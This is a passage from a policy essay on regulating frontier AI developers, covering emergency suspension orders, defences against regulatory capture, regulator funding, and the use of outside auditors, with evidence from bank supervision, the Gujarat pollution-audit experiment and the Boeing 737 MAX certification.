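The developer could get written reasons within 24 hours, including the evidence and what it must do to end the order. The public could get a short notice within three days. The order would lapse after seven days unless a judge with the necessary security clearance heard from both the developer and the regulator and confirmed it. Confirmation might last two weeks, and officials would need up-to-date evidence to renew it. By then, the judge would apply the stricter standard for an ordinary suspension instead of requiring only reasonable grounds for concern.

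Under this rule, the order to Anthropic would have ended on 19 June unless a judge confirmed it. Officials would have had to answer the company's claim that weaker models could do the same things, and the judge could have asked whether a narrower order would work. The suspension might still have lasted 18 days, but Anthropic's customers would have known the reason for it.

If an order expires automatically, a dangerous model could return because officials were slow. A developer could also try to withhold its logs until the order expires, so the judge should be able to extend the order for as long as the developer withholds them. California's proposed shutdown power leaves it to the developer to challenge an order in court. Requiring a judge to confirm the order would make officials go to court instead, which they can do more easily than a small developer without a large legal team.

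The power should also cover models deployed internally. Once the public has downloaded a model, officials can do little more than warn likely victims and help them fix the weaknesses it could exploit.

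## Protecting the regulator's staff and leadership from capture

A regulator needs defences against capture beyond courts and published criteria. These can protect a developer from officials who are too harsh, but they do little about officials who are too lenient, because a developer won't appeal against a decision in its favour and outsiders may never hear of it.

### How an industry gains influence

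The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation, because a government can subsidise them or keep out their competitors. ProMarket (2021) explains why he expected them to get it. Firms are few and well informed, so they can organise to lobby, pay for election campaigns and offer politicians jobs later, while consumers are numerous, ill-informed and unorganised. Suppose a weak safety rule saves five developers $1 billion in total and costs 200 million users the same amount. Each developer gains $200 million, which would justify a large lobbying budget, but each user loses only $5.

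Stigler concluded that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and benefits most from it. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, although people now identify the article with the idea. An essay in ProMarket argues that he overclaimed, and many industries do fight the rules they have to obey.

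Capture of an AI regulator may also differ from the classic form, in which established firms use strict rules to keep out newcomers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. It predicts that a central AI regulator would face pressure from many other groups whose income AI threatens, including lawyers, universities and media companies.

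Officials may respond to a material incentive, usually the prospect of a better-paid job at a firm they regulate. In cultural capture, which the legal scholar James Kwak described in financial regulation, officials side with the industry without any such incentive, because they see its people as members of their own group, mix with them socially, or defer to them as cleverer and more successful. An examiner who spends two years among a developer's engineers may sincerely adopt their view that a particular risk is far-fetched.

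Officials with no job offer from a company and no friends there may still depend on it for information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who recognise their ignorance of AI seek expertise from the dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the advice they give. An official may be able to spot a false number in a developer's report, but will find it much harder to notice that the developer measured the wrong thing.

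### What would prove capture

*Preventing Regulatory Capture*, edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, sets a demanding standard for proving capture. Anyone alleging it has to state what the public interest required and show that policy moved away from it, towards what the industry wanted. They also have to show that the industry sought this change and acted in ways that could plausibly have caused it.

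Carpenter and Moss warn against diagnosing capture too readily, because a wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong remedy. For example, reformers might blame capture for a lenient decision that really came from a shortage of staff. If they then banned most contact with industry, the regulator would know even less about the companies it supervises.

President Trump's withdrawal of the order that would have given the government 90 days to review each new model is hard to judge by this standard. Industry's allies influenced the decision, but a critic would also have to show that the public needed the longer review. A regulator can take precautions against capture without proving that it has happened.

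### Federal and state examiners at the same banks

The best evidence on lenient supervision comes from an American rule that sends two kinds of examiner to the same banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) studied state-chartered banks, where state and federal examiners began taking turns after a 1994 law. The federal examiners work for either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), and each turn usually lasts 12 or 18 months. Because a timetable decides who comes next, a bank can't choose the gentler examiner, and neither kind systematically arrives when banks are in worse shape.

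Examiners rate each bank from 1 (the best) to 5, and only banks rated 1 or 2 take part in the rotation. Federal examiners made most of the downgrades between 1996 and 2010.

| Downgrades | Share by federal examiners | Share by state examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Banks that the Federal Reserve shares with a state | 73% | 27% |
| Banks that the FDIC shares with a state | 60% | 40% |
| All banks in the study | 62% | 38% |
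| All banks, downgrades to 3 or worse only | 69% | 31% |

State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, which partly undid the federal downgrades. The gap was widest in the ratings of banks' management, where examiners have the most discretion. Banks also held more capital and reported more bad loans and lower profits while federal examiners were in charge.

Agarwal and colleagues found that states whose examiners were more lenient than the federal ones had more bank failures, and that a wide gap between a bank's state and federal ratings predicted serious trouble later. These correlations are weaker evidence than the rotation itself, and a lenient rating could still be correct, but they suggest that leniency delayed banks in fixing their problems.

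The study's 2012 draft attributed some of the differences between states to capture by industry. The 2013 version found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the "revolving door" (moves between government and industry). State examiners were gentler mainly because they cared about the local economy, especially unemployment, and because their agencies lacked money and skilled staff. An AI official might similarly go easy on a developer to protect jobs or a national lead, without wanting anything from the company.

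An AI regulator could not easily use the same statistics to check its own staff. It would need about 135 downgrades to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 62–38 split from an even one. At 24 releases a year, that would take more than five years even if every review ended in a downgrade. The regulator would learn more by giving a second team the same file, as suggested earlier.

### Jobs after government

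The prospect of a job in industry may lead an examiner to go easy on a possible employer, or to work harder to show off skills that employers would pay for.

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, followed the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Overall, the evidence fitted the idea that future jobs encourage tougher enforcement, although there were some signs of lawyers seeking favour with employers. An investigator at a watchdog group told The New York Times that the study covered only lawyers involved in litigation, while his group had found former officials contacting the agency long before cases got that far. This is an important gap, because the biggest favour an official can do for a firm is to drop the case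 before it reaches court.

In their 2018 study, *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them.

The difference may be due to how visible the work is. A trial lawyer impresses employers by doing well in public, but a patent examiner makes most decisions at a desk, where a favour is easier to hide. Supervision of AI developers would be mostly confidential, so the patent study is probably the closer comparison. The evidence is far from settled, however, and Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, call the research on the SEC inconclusive.

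### An audit of one regulator's defences

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined how well bank regulators protect themselves from capture. Its report *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) covers the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which had about 720 examiners supervising 20 of the largest national banks. GAO interviewed 69 supervisory staff, read the files of three examinations, and analysed 3,622 decisions about which staff had to stay away from which banks.

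Reviewers found that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, did not require examination teams to record the internal discussions, or the conversations with banks, that led to important decisions. It also required teams to delete drafts of key documents. Someone could therefore remove a serious criticism between the first draft and the letter to the bank, leaving no record of who had done so. The OCC relied on employees to mention conflicts of interest and did not require managers to check for them when choosing a team. The agency did list capture as a risk, but measured it only by the tone of its media coverage and by how often examiners rotated.

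From 2015 to 2017, 610 employees left the OCC for reasons other than retirement, and 86 told the agency they were leaving for banks or similar firms. Of those 86, 59 had heard about the new job through personal connections or from bank officials who contacted them.

The OCC agreed with one of GAO's nine recommendations, disagreed with five and took no position on the other three. The audit tested the agency's safeguards, so it can't establish whether any bank had captured the agency, but it shows that a regulator can be aware of the danger and still keep records too poor to detect capture.

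### Early evidence from AI policy

Research on capture in AI policy is much less developed. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions in early 2024. They did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured American AI policy, but many worried about industry's influence, and most feared that rules would be weak or absent.

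| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence through academic research | 10 |
| Managing what information officials receive | 9 |
| Officials' deference to industry's status | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

These numbers show which channels experts noticed, but a channel few people notice could still be powerful. Lobbying at least leaves public records. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that in 2023 the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% and industry hired 85% of those in Washington. A former congressional staffer told them that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they have far more data than anyone else. None of the experts suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry the way Kwak had seen financial regulators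 identify with theirs, but hardly any AI regulators existed yet.

Some people have already moved between government and AI companies. Cédric O, a former senior French official, co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. One expert expected companies to compete to hire the people who wrote the first AI rules, because they would have valuable contacts. The shortage of independent experts makes such moves more likely.

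In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for 27 patterns of corporate influence in 100 articles about the negotiation of the AI Act and three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. They found 249 cases. The most common were arguments that regulation stifles innovation, and companies breaking existing law or interpreting it contentiously. They also describe former policymakers who went to work for major AI companies, and officials who owned shares in companies their governments regulated.

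The study is a useful catalogue of tactics. But a company that says a rule will slow innovation may be right, and a count of press reports can't measure how often such arguments changed a decision. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, most of these cases would be reasons to investigate. Good public figures on the pay gap between government and AI companies are even harder to find.

### Protective measures and what they cost

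Wills discusses most of the usual defences in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*. Each takes some of the regulator's time or reduces its expertise, and none prevents every form of capture.

Moving examiners between firms gives them less time to form attachments. It also makes a favour less valuable to the firm, because the next examiner may reverse it. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) moves the head of each large-bank team to another bank every five years. Other team leaders must rotate every ten years, but they can do so by switching to a different subject at the same bank, so one could spend 20 years there.

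The main drawback of rotating examiners among developers is lost knowledge. If a new examiner takes a year to understand a developer, that year is a third of a three-year posting but only a fifth of a five-year one. An AI regulator could replace a quarter of each team every year, so that most members always knew the developer. However, rotation among five developers would not reduce examiners' attachment to the industry as a whole.

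GAO has urged the FDIC to adopt rotation as well, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*. The case for rotation rests mostly on common sense. Agarwal and colleagues studied alternation between agencies, so their study can't show whether moving people within one agency makes them stricter.

**Cooling-off periods** delay the reward of a job in industry. American law forbids some senior bank examiners, for a year after leaving government, to accept pay from a bank they oversaw for at least two of their last 12 months in the job. An AI regulator should base such a rule on the work an official did rather than on seniority, because a junior specialist may run the test that determines whether a model is released.

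Long bans discourage people from joining the regulator, and GAO warns that too many restrictions shrink the talent pool. Suppose an examiner earns $200,000 and could earn $800,000 at a developer. A one-year ban costs that person $600,000 if they stay on their old pay, and more if they can't find other work. The government could keep paying former examiners their old salaries during the ban. If ten left for developers each year, this would cost $2 million, or about 6% of the $31.5 million estimated earlier for supervising five developers.

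Wills suggests a ban of several years on moving to industry, which seems too long for specialists whose knowledge can go out of date within a year. The evidence on job moves is also too mixed to support a very long ban, since the hope of a later job may make some officials work harder. Rules for people arriving from industry are easier to justify. The OCC keeps new examiners away from any bank that employed them in the previous two years, and an AI regulator could also require recruits to sell their shares in developers.

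In a **horizontal examination**, officials put the same question to every developer, so a team that has grown too close to the company it supervises has to defend its answer alongside those of other teams. This weakens the team's attachment to a single firm and its dependence on that firm's account of what is normal. It won't help if all the examiners share the industry's assumptions. Specialists who visit every developer also know each one less well than a permanent team does. Bank supervisors did more of these examinations after the 2008 crisis mainly to find risks that banks shared, so the evidence that the examinations prevent capture is indirect.

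**Overlapping agencies.** A developer that has influence over one agency may still have to face another. How much this helps depends on whether each agency can act alone. Suppose each of two agencies independently has a 20% chance of being under a developer's influence. If either can act alone, the developer must influence both to block action, and the chance of that is 4%. If the law requires both to agree, influence over one is enough, and the chance that at least one is under influence is 36%.

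The bank study suggests that having regulators take turns is a poor way to divide the work. Before the rotation began, federal and state regulators both oversaw the banks in every period. Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision was significantly more lenient once the examiners alternated. They also cite a congressional investigation that blamed much of the 2008 failure of Washington Mutual, then the sixth-largest American bank, on delays caused by inconsistent oversight from two regulators. Two agencies that can each act alone avoid such delays, but the developer has to answer more questions and may receive conflicting orders. Sharing evidence would reduce the extra work, though each agency should still reach its own conclusion.

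In a peer review, colleagues from another team or officials from another regulator re-examine a decision. This limits what a firm gains by influencing one examiner, and outside reviewers may question habits that the agency's own staff take for granted. In 2013 the OCC commissioned a group of international auditors to review its supervision of large banks. GAO's argument for such reviews is sound, but GAO has not measured how many biased decisions they prevent.

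Reviewing a regulator's decision before a release takes time, but waiting until afterwards may be too late. An AI regulator could require advance review of its decision on any release that the developer can't undo, and have a sample of its other decisions reviewed later. Reviewers would need the drafts, the objections and a log of contacts with the company, so the regulator would have to keep its drafts, unlike the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which deleted drafts.

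A team can ask one member to argue against its conclusion, which may expose assumptions it has absorbed from the developer. This takes perhaps a day, but the role can easily become a formality. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that groups produced better ideas when someone really disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. A regulator should therefore hire people with different views and protect those who object. At the OCC, an examiner who disagrees with a superior can appeal to an ombudsman outside the chain of command. The examiner can't stay anonymous, but the rules forbid managers to retaliate.

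Ayres and Braithwaite propose giving public-interest groups access to the regulator's information, a seat in its negotiations with firms, and the same right it has to go to court. This makes quiet deals harder and lets officials hear arguments that don't come from the developer. It would also slow negotiations and increase the risk of leaks, so an AI regulator might admit only a few representatives with security clearance. The groups can have their own agendas, and Ayres and Braithwaite want them to compete for the role so that none can take it for granted.

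Inviting public-interest groups to take part achieves little if they lack money and technical help. In their 2006 study *A Bias Towards Business?*, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined nearly 1,700 public comments on federal rules and found that only comments from business influenced the final rules. A grant for technical staff would probably help a public-interest group more than another chance to comment.

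### Who pays the regulator

When a regulator is funded by appropriation, the legislature sets its budget, usually every year. Developers can lobby the legislators, and a regulator that angers a popular company may have its budget cut and lose staff the following year. Legislators may also be slow to raise the budget when developers start releasing more models.

Fees from developers can grow with the industry, but according to GAO, a regulator that depends on banks' fees may feel pressure to attract and keep banks. American banks can sometimes change regulators by changing their legal form. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, did so in 2007 after two of its regulators had grown more critical of its lending practices. If five developers shared the cost of an AI regulator equally, each would provide a fifth of the regulator's income, so a threat by any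 one of them to leave would be serious.

A legislature can remove most of this danger by making the fees compulsory, setting them by a formula and giving developers no choice of regulator. It should not repeat the FDA's arrangement, which tied the fees to quick decisions.

The Paypers reports that New York's new AI centre at Binghamton University has $55 million in donations and capital behind it, and that it will help a new state office review developers' safety frameworks. Donations can free such a centre from relying on annual budget votes and on fees from the companies it studies. But donors may attach conditions, own shares in AI companies or decide not to give again. Employing forty people at $300,000 each per year would use up $55 million in about four and a half years, or sooner if some of the money went to buildings and computers. The centre could protect its independence by publishing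 its donors' names and conditions, and by refusing money from developers and their major investors.

Compulsory fees, set by a formula that lasts several years, look like the best way to fund a regulator. Donations suit research better, because a donor's withdrawal there would not interrupt a decision about a developer.

### Pressure from elected officials

Political pressure is a separate threat to independence. A president or minister may want a lenient decision because of an election, unemployment or rivalry with another country, even if no company has asked for one. Rotation and cooling-off periods for examiners do nothing about this. Politicians can also press for harsher treatment, for example if a president wants officials to punish a company that has criticised the government.

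Elected officials are entitled to set a regulator's aims, and an agency that answered to nobody would be dangerous too. A reasonable rule would allow public instructions that apply to every developer but forbid private ones about a particular company. For example, a government could publicly instruct the regulator to give more weight to cyberattacks, but it should not call the regulator to ask that one company's model be cleared by Friday.

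The law could require ministers to put any instruction about a named developer in writing and the regulator to publish it, after a delay if needed for security. The head of the agency could serve a fixed term and be removed early only for misconduct or incapacity. This would make a weak leader harder to replace, which is a drawback when the technology changes so quickly. A board is harder to pressure than one person but slower to decide, so the head could issue emergency orders alone but need the board's approval to drop a serious finding.

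### Excessive severity

Even an agency that resists both industry and politicians can decide badly because its staff fear blame. Officials have a personal reason to delay too much. The public may learn who approved a dangerous model, but if a safe model waits two months for no good reason, the people who would have benefited may never know what they missed.

Some defences against capture make regulators more likely to restrict safe models. If two agencies can each restrict a model alone, and each wrongly restricts 5% of safe models, together they will restrict nearly 10% of them, provided their mistakes are independent. Examiners will also lean towards severity if they know that reviewers check only for leniency.

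Harshness towards one company may be a form of capture, as in Stigler's account of firms that use the state against their competitors. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to adopt their existing practices, so that they avoid new costs while competitors have to catch up. An official who is tough on a small developer may unknowingly be helping a larger one. When a company reports a danger in a competitor's model, officials should note the company's interest but still test the claim, because it may be true.

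Peer reviewers should sample refusals, restrictions and delays as well as approvals, and judge each decision by the evidence available at the time. If courts kept narrowing the regulator's orders while reviewers found few faults in its approvals, the regulator would probably need to become less strict.

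## Using outside auditors and industry-funded bodies

Rotation, peer review and second opinions all need qualified examiners, and governments have very few. Governments could get round this shortage by letting private organisations do some of the checking. A developer might hire its own auditor or use an independent verifier, a private body that the government has approved to check developers against a standard. The industry could also jointly fund one organisation to examine every developer.

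### Why regulators delegate

Private bodies can hire faster than a government, pay market salaries, and take on more staff when developers release more models. One outside team could do the reviews that the understaffed regulator in the first section never reached. The savings can be large. In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, the acting head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told the Senate that his agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the certification work it delegated.

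The gain in expertise is less certain. If a verifier hires ten testers away from the government's testing centre, the country has no more testers than before. Delegation adds expertise only if private bodies attract people who would never have worked for the government, which is plausible given the salaries these bodies pay.

Delegation can also reintroduce capture. A regulator might have strict rules about its own staff's contacts and later jobs but rely on a report by an auditor that the developer chose and pays. That auditor wants the developer to hire it again, so it has a reason to be lenient even if nobody asks it to be.

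A developer can benefit from choosing its auditor even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each of four auditors has a 20% chance of passing a model with a serious flaw. If the regulator assigns one of them, the model has a 20% chance of passing. If the developer can consult all four in turn and submit the first favourable report, the chance rises to 59% (1 − 0.8⁴), provided the auditors' mistakes are independent. The regulator could require developers to register every audit before it starts and hand over every report, but developers would still learn over the years which auditor was the most lenient.

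Who pays an auditor seems to matter in practice too. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

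### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix this conflict comes from a field experiment that Duflo and her co-authors ran in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 the state's High Court had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution, and reported to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

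As safeguards, the board recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for false reports. No audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, but this rule achieved little because the plant could choose the next auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, though a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements. The board thought the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

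Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They assigned 233 plants to the new system at random and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
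- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

Near the end, the researchers also repeated readings at some plants in the old system and found that 29% of the audit readings there falsely showed the plant was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass, which implies a rate of about 6%.

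In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems at once. Those firms reported more truthfully under the new rules, so better auditors can't explain the difference.

The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at those in the old one. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the researchers' own network, puts the reduction at 28%. The drop came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants. Part of it reflects a few extremely dirty plants in the old system, and capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

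The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. This was probably because the board seldom took strong action against less serious pollution. It threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in under 10% of cases where its inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, compared with more than 70% of cases above ten times the limit. Accurate audits therefore gave only the worst polluters much reason to cut their pollution.

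The experiment tested the four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests they helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat checks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. With repeat checks but no random assignment, auditors with a reputation for leniency would still win clients. And random assignment would not be enough if the fee didn't cover the cost of the tests.

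They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits. The results cover only two years, and the people who repeated the readings might eventually have colluded with the auditors. Gujarat adopted the approach statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors at random, so officials can't do favours either, and plants pay a fixed price.

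### What carries over to AI

Central payment is the easiest part to copy. A regulator could charge developers by a formula and pay the verifiers itself. It would also need to forbid verifiers from doing other paid work for developers, because a verifier hoping for a consulting contract might go easy on a developer.

Random assignment is harder in a small market. Gujarat had more than 30 audit firms, but only three organisations may be able to examine a frontier model. If one of them recently worked for the developer, the regulator has two left to choose from. An auditor also needs time to understand a complicated client, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in such cases. A verifier might stay with an AI developer for three years, as long as the regulator chose both the verifier and its successor.

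Repeat checks are in one way easier for AI than for pollution. A plant's emissions change from week to week, but a developer can keep an exact copy of a model for a second team to test. However, the regulator would have to repeat a larger share of the work if each verifier reviewed only a few models. An audit team in Gujarat could take on up to 15 plants a year. If each plant had a 20% chance of a repeat check, a team with 15 plants would have only a 3.5% chance of avoiding them all (0.8¹⁵). At the same rate, a verifier that reviewed six AI models a year would have a 26% chance. Raising the rate to 50% would reduce that to 1.6%.

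Payment for accuracy carries over least well to AI. Pollution has legal limits and a standard method of measurement, so a second reading is a reasonable guide to the truth. A second test of an AI model is not yet as reliable a guide, as METR's conflicting estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. A regulator that paid verifiers for agreeing with a second team would encourage both teams to use the most conventional tests, and a verifier might lose money for finding an unusual flaw.

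A better method might be to plant faults. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the person in charge secretly changes something and sees whether the agent reports it. For example, officials could have a developer's security staff switch off one safeguard in a test copy of a model without telling the verifier. A verifier that missed several planted faults would lose its approval. The test only shows whether a verifier can find faults that officials have thought of, but it gives the regulator some known answers to check the verifier's work against.

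The lesson about penalties applies fully to AI. An honest report changes a developer's behaviour only if someone will act on it, and California officials can't delay a release no matter how serious the report's findings are.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees. Boeing selected and paid these employees, who were supposed to represent the FAA while checking the company's designs. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

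A June 2020 timeline of the certification by the Transportation Department's inspector general shows that the FAA at first delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. Boeing had meanwhile made MCAS considerably more powerful, but important FAA staff did not know the details. In a second report, in February 2021, the inspector general concluded that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

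According to the House Transportation Committee's final report, published in September 2020, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who checked the company's work for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees with FAA duties who replied had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

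Not every inquiry blamed delegation itself. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary reported in January 2020 that the FAA's certification system was effective and recommended improving delegation rather than ending it. Flying had become much safer over decades of FAA delegation. The accidents also had causes that a different checker might have missed, such as mistaken assumptions about how quickly pilots would react.

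Both views are compatible with the narrower conclusion that delegation is most dangerous when the regulator no longer knows enough to notice that a routine matter has become serious. Because earlier models were harmless, an AI regulator might leave tests of hacking ability to a verifier, and then fail to take the work back after a large jump in capability. The delegation should therefore lapse whenever a developer makes a major change, and resume only if officials renew it.

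Boeing's checkers were its own employees, so they were also more dependent on the company they checked than Gujarat's auditors, who had other clients. In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA a say in which company employees could represent it and prohibited managers from interfering with them. AI verifiers will need similar protection, including a right to call the regulator without asking the developer first.

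### Private regulators and liability protection

Some proposals would give private bodies a much larger role than checking. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, who later advised California on its AI laws, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy regulation from one of them. The government would set targets, such as a maximum accident rate. The private regulators would compete to find better and cheaper ways to meet them, and the government would revoke the licence of any that failed to do so.

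Private regulators could bring money and talent into regulation and change their methods faster than legislation can. But developers would choose and pay their regulators, as plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors, so private regulators could also compete by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark recognise this risk and rely on the government to police it.

The government can oversee private regulators if it can measure their results. It could soon spot one whose clients leaked users' conversations twice as often as other regulators' clients did. But as the earlier arithmetic on risk scores showed, a clean record is almost no evidence about the risk of rare catastrophes. Regulatory markets therefore work much better for frequent harms than for the rare ones that worry people most about frontier AI.

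Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that the government authorise and oversee private bodies that certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused their models.

Protection from lawsuits would give developers a reason to join Ball's plan voluntarily, but liability also gives them a reason to be careful. Suppose an extra safeguard costs $5 million and would prevent $20 million of harm from misuse. A developer that has to pay for the harm will install the safeguard, while one protected from lawsuits saves $5 million by leaving it out, unless its certifier insists. The certifier would have to replace much of the deterrence that lawsuits had provided, while depending on the developer for business. Ball's plan looks safer where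 courts already deter misuse badly, for example because a victim can't trace the harm to a model or because the damage would exceed what the developer could pay.

### Audit and verifier laws in the states

California has passed two laws that could create a market for verifiers. According to Random Lengths News, SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations that assess the safety and risks of AI models. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up work on both.

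A public register makes it easier to exclude an auditor with a bad record or a financial interest in its client, but by itself it doesn't stop a developer from choosing the most lenient auditor on the list. The November recommendations would make verification compulsory. If the legislature agrees, it should also decide who assigns the verifiers, because Gujarat's audits before the experiment were compulsory too, and companies could choose their own auditors.

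Illinois will require audits of large developers from 2028. A company that releases a model every month could release more than a dozen before then. The delay gives auditors time to learn the work, and Illinois could also use it to build in repeat checks. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited firm hired the auditor directly, so a state that wants a different arrangement will probably have to write it into the law.

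### An industry-funded standards body

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a single standards body for frontier AI on 14 July 2026. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that oversees American brokers and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that developers would fund the new body, which would examine models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous.

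The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes a process in which developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of hacking, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of deploying a model in the United States once the process had proved itself.

A body that works for the whole industry has a clear advantage over competing verifiers because a developer can't switch to a gentler one. It could also compare developers and employ specialists whom no single company would need all year. Giving it the power to coordinate a slowdown might be valuable too, since a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors.

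But the developers could still influence the body as a group. All of them might prefer tests that their current models already pass, or rules that a new competitor would find expensive. The Council on Foreign Relations compares industry funding to companies paying for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA requires public members to outnumber industry representatives on its board, but public members can also develop conflicts of interest.

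The council proposal would therefore separate three jobs. Only funders outside the industry would pay for writing the standards that define "safe" and "tested". Developers could pay for shared testing equipment, and evaluation would be a third, separate function. This separation is sensible because whoever writes the standard can decide the result before any test begins. According to the proposal, the body would also have early access to every developer's models, which would make it one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

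FINRA's authority also depends on government backing. Brokers have to accept its examinations, whereas AI developers now decide for each release what outsiders may see, under confidentiality agreements. If a similar body for AI began with voluntary access, it would learn least about the developers that had the most to hide.

The idea has some support in the administration. Bloomberg reported in July that the White House was considering a proposal based on FINRA. In October, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) said that Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, might allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton knows the model well from his time at the Securities and Exchange Commission.

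### Government examiners first, private verifiers later

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) thinks no healthy market for verifiers exists yet, so its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would have federal examiners do all the checking at first. Once an official certified that enough accredited verifiers existed for a kind of risk, such as hacking, the developer would face two examinations for that risk, one by the government and one by a verifier the developer chose. In the last phase, the government would assign a second verifier to take over most of its own examinations, but would always carry out some itself.

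ARI would let a verifier judge whether a developer follows its own safety framework, but would let only the government judge whether that framework is good enough. An auditor can easily confuse the two questions, but they differ because a developer can comply fully with a weak framework.

The assigned verifier matters more than the one the developer chooses. Suppose again that an honest verifier misses a serious flaw 20% of the time. Two honest verifiers working independently would both miss it only 4% of the time. If the developer chooses a verifier that always approves, the flaw gets through 20% of the time, the same as with the assigned verifier alone. The chosen verifier is then useful mainly as a warning, because ARI would have officials investigate whenever the two reports differed markedly.

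The plan includes most of what worked in Gujarat. Developers' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, verifiers would rotate, and officials would inspect the verifiers' work. ARI would also limit how much of a verifier's income could come from one developer, but this limit would have to be set carefully because the industry is so small. With a 10% cap, a verifier that served five developers would have to earn at least half of its income from other clients.

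Under ARI's proposal, unlike Ball's, passing an examination would not protect developers from lawsuits. Verifiers might have some protection while the government was also checking the same risks, but would lose it once the public relied mainly on them. This seems the better arrangement, although insurance against such large claims could be expensive enough to keep small verifiers out of the market.

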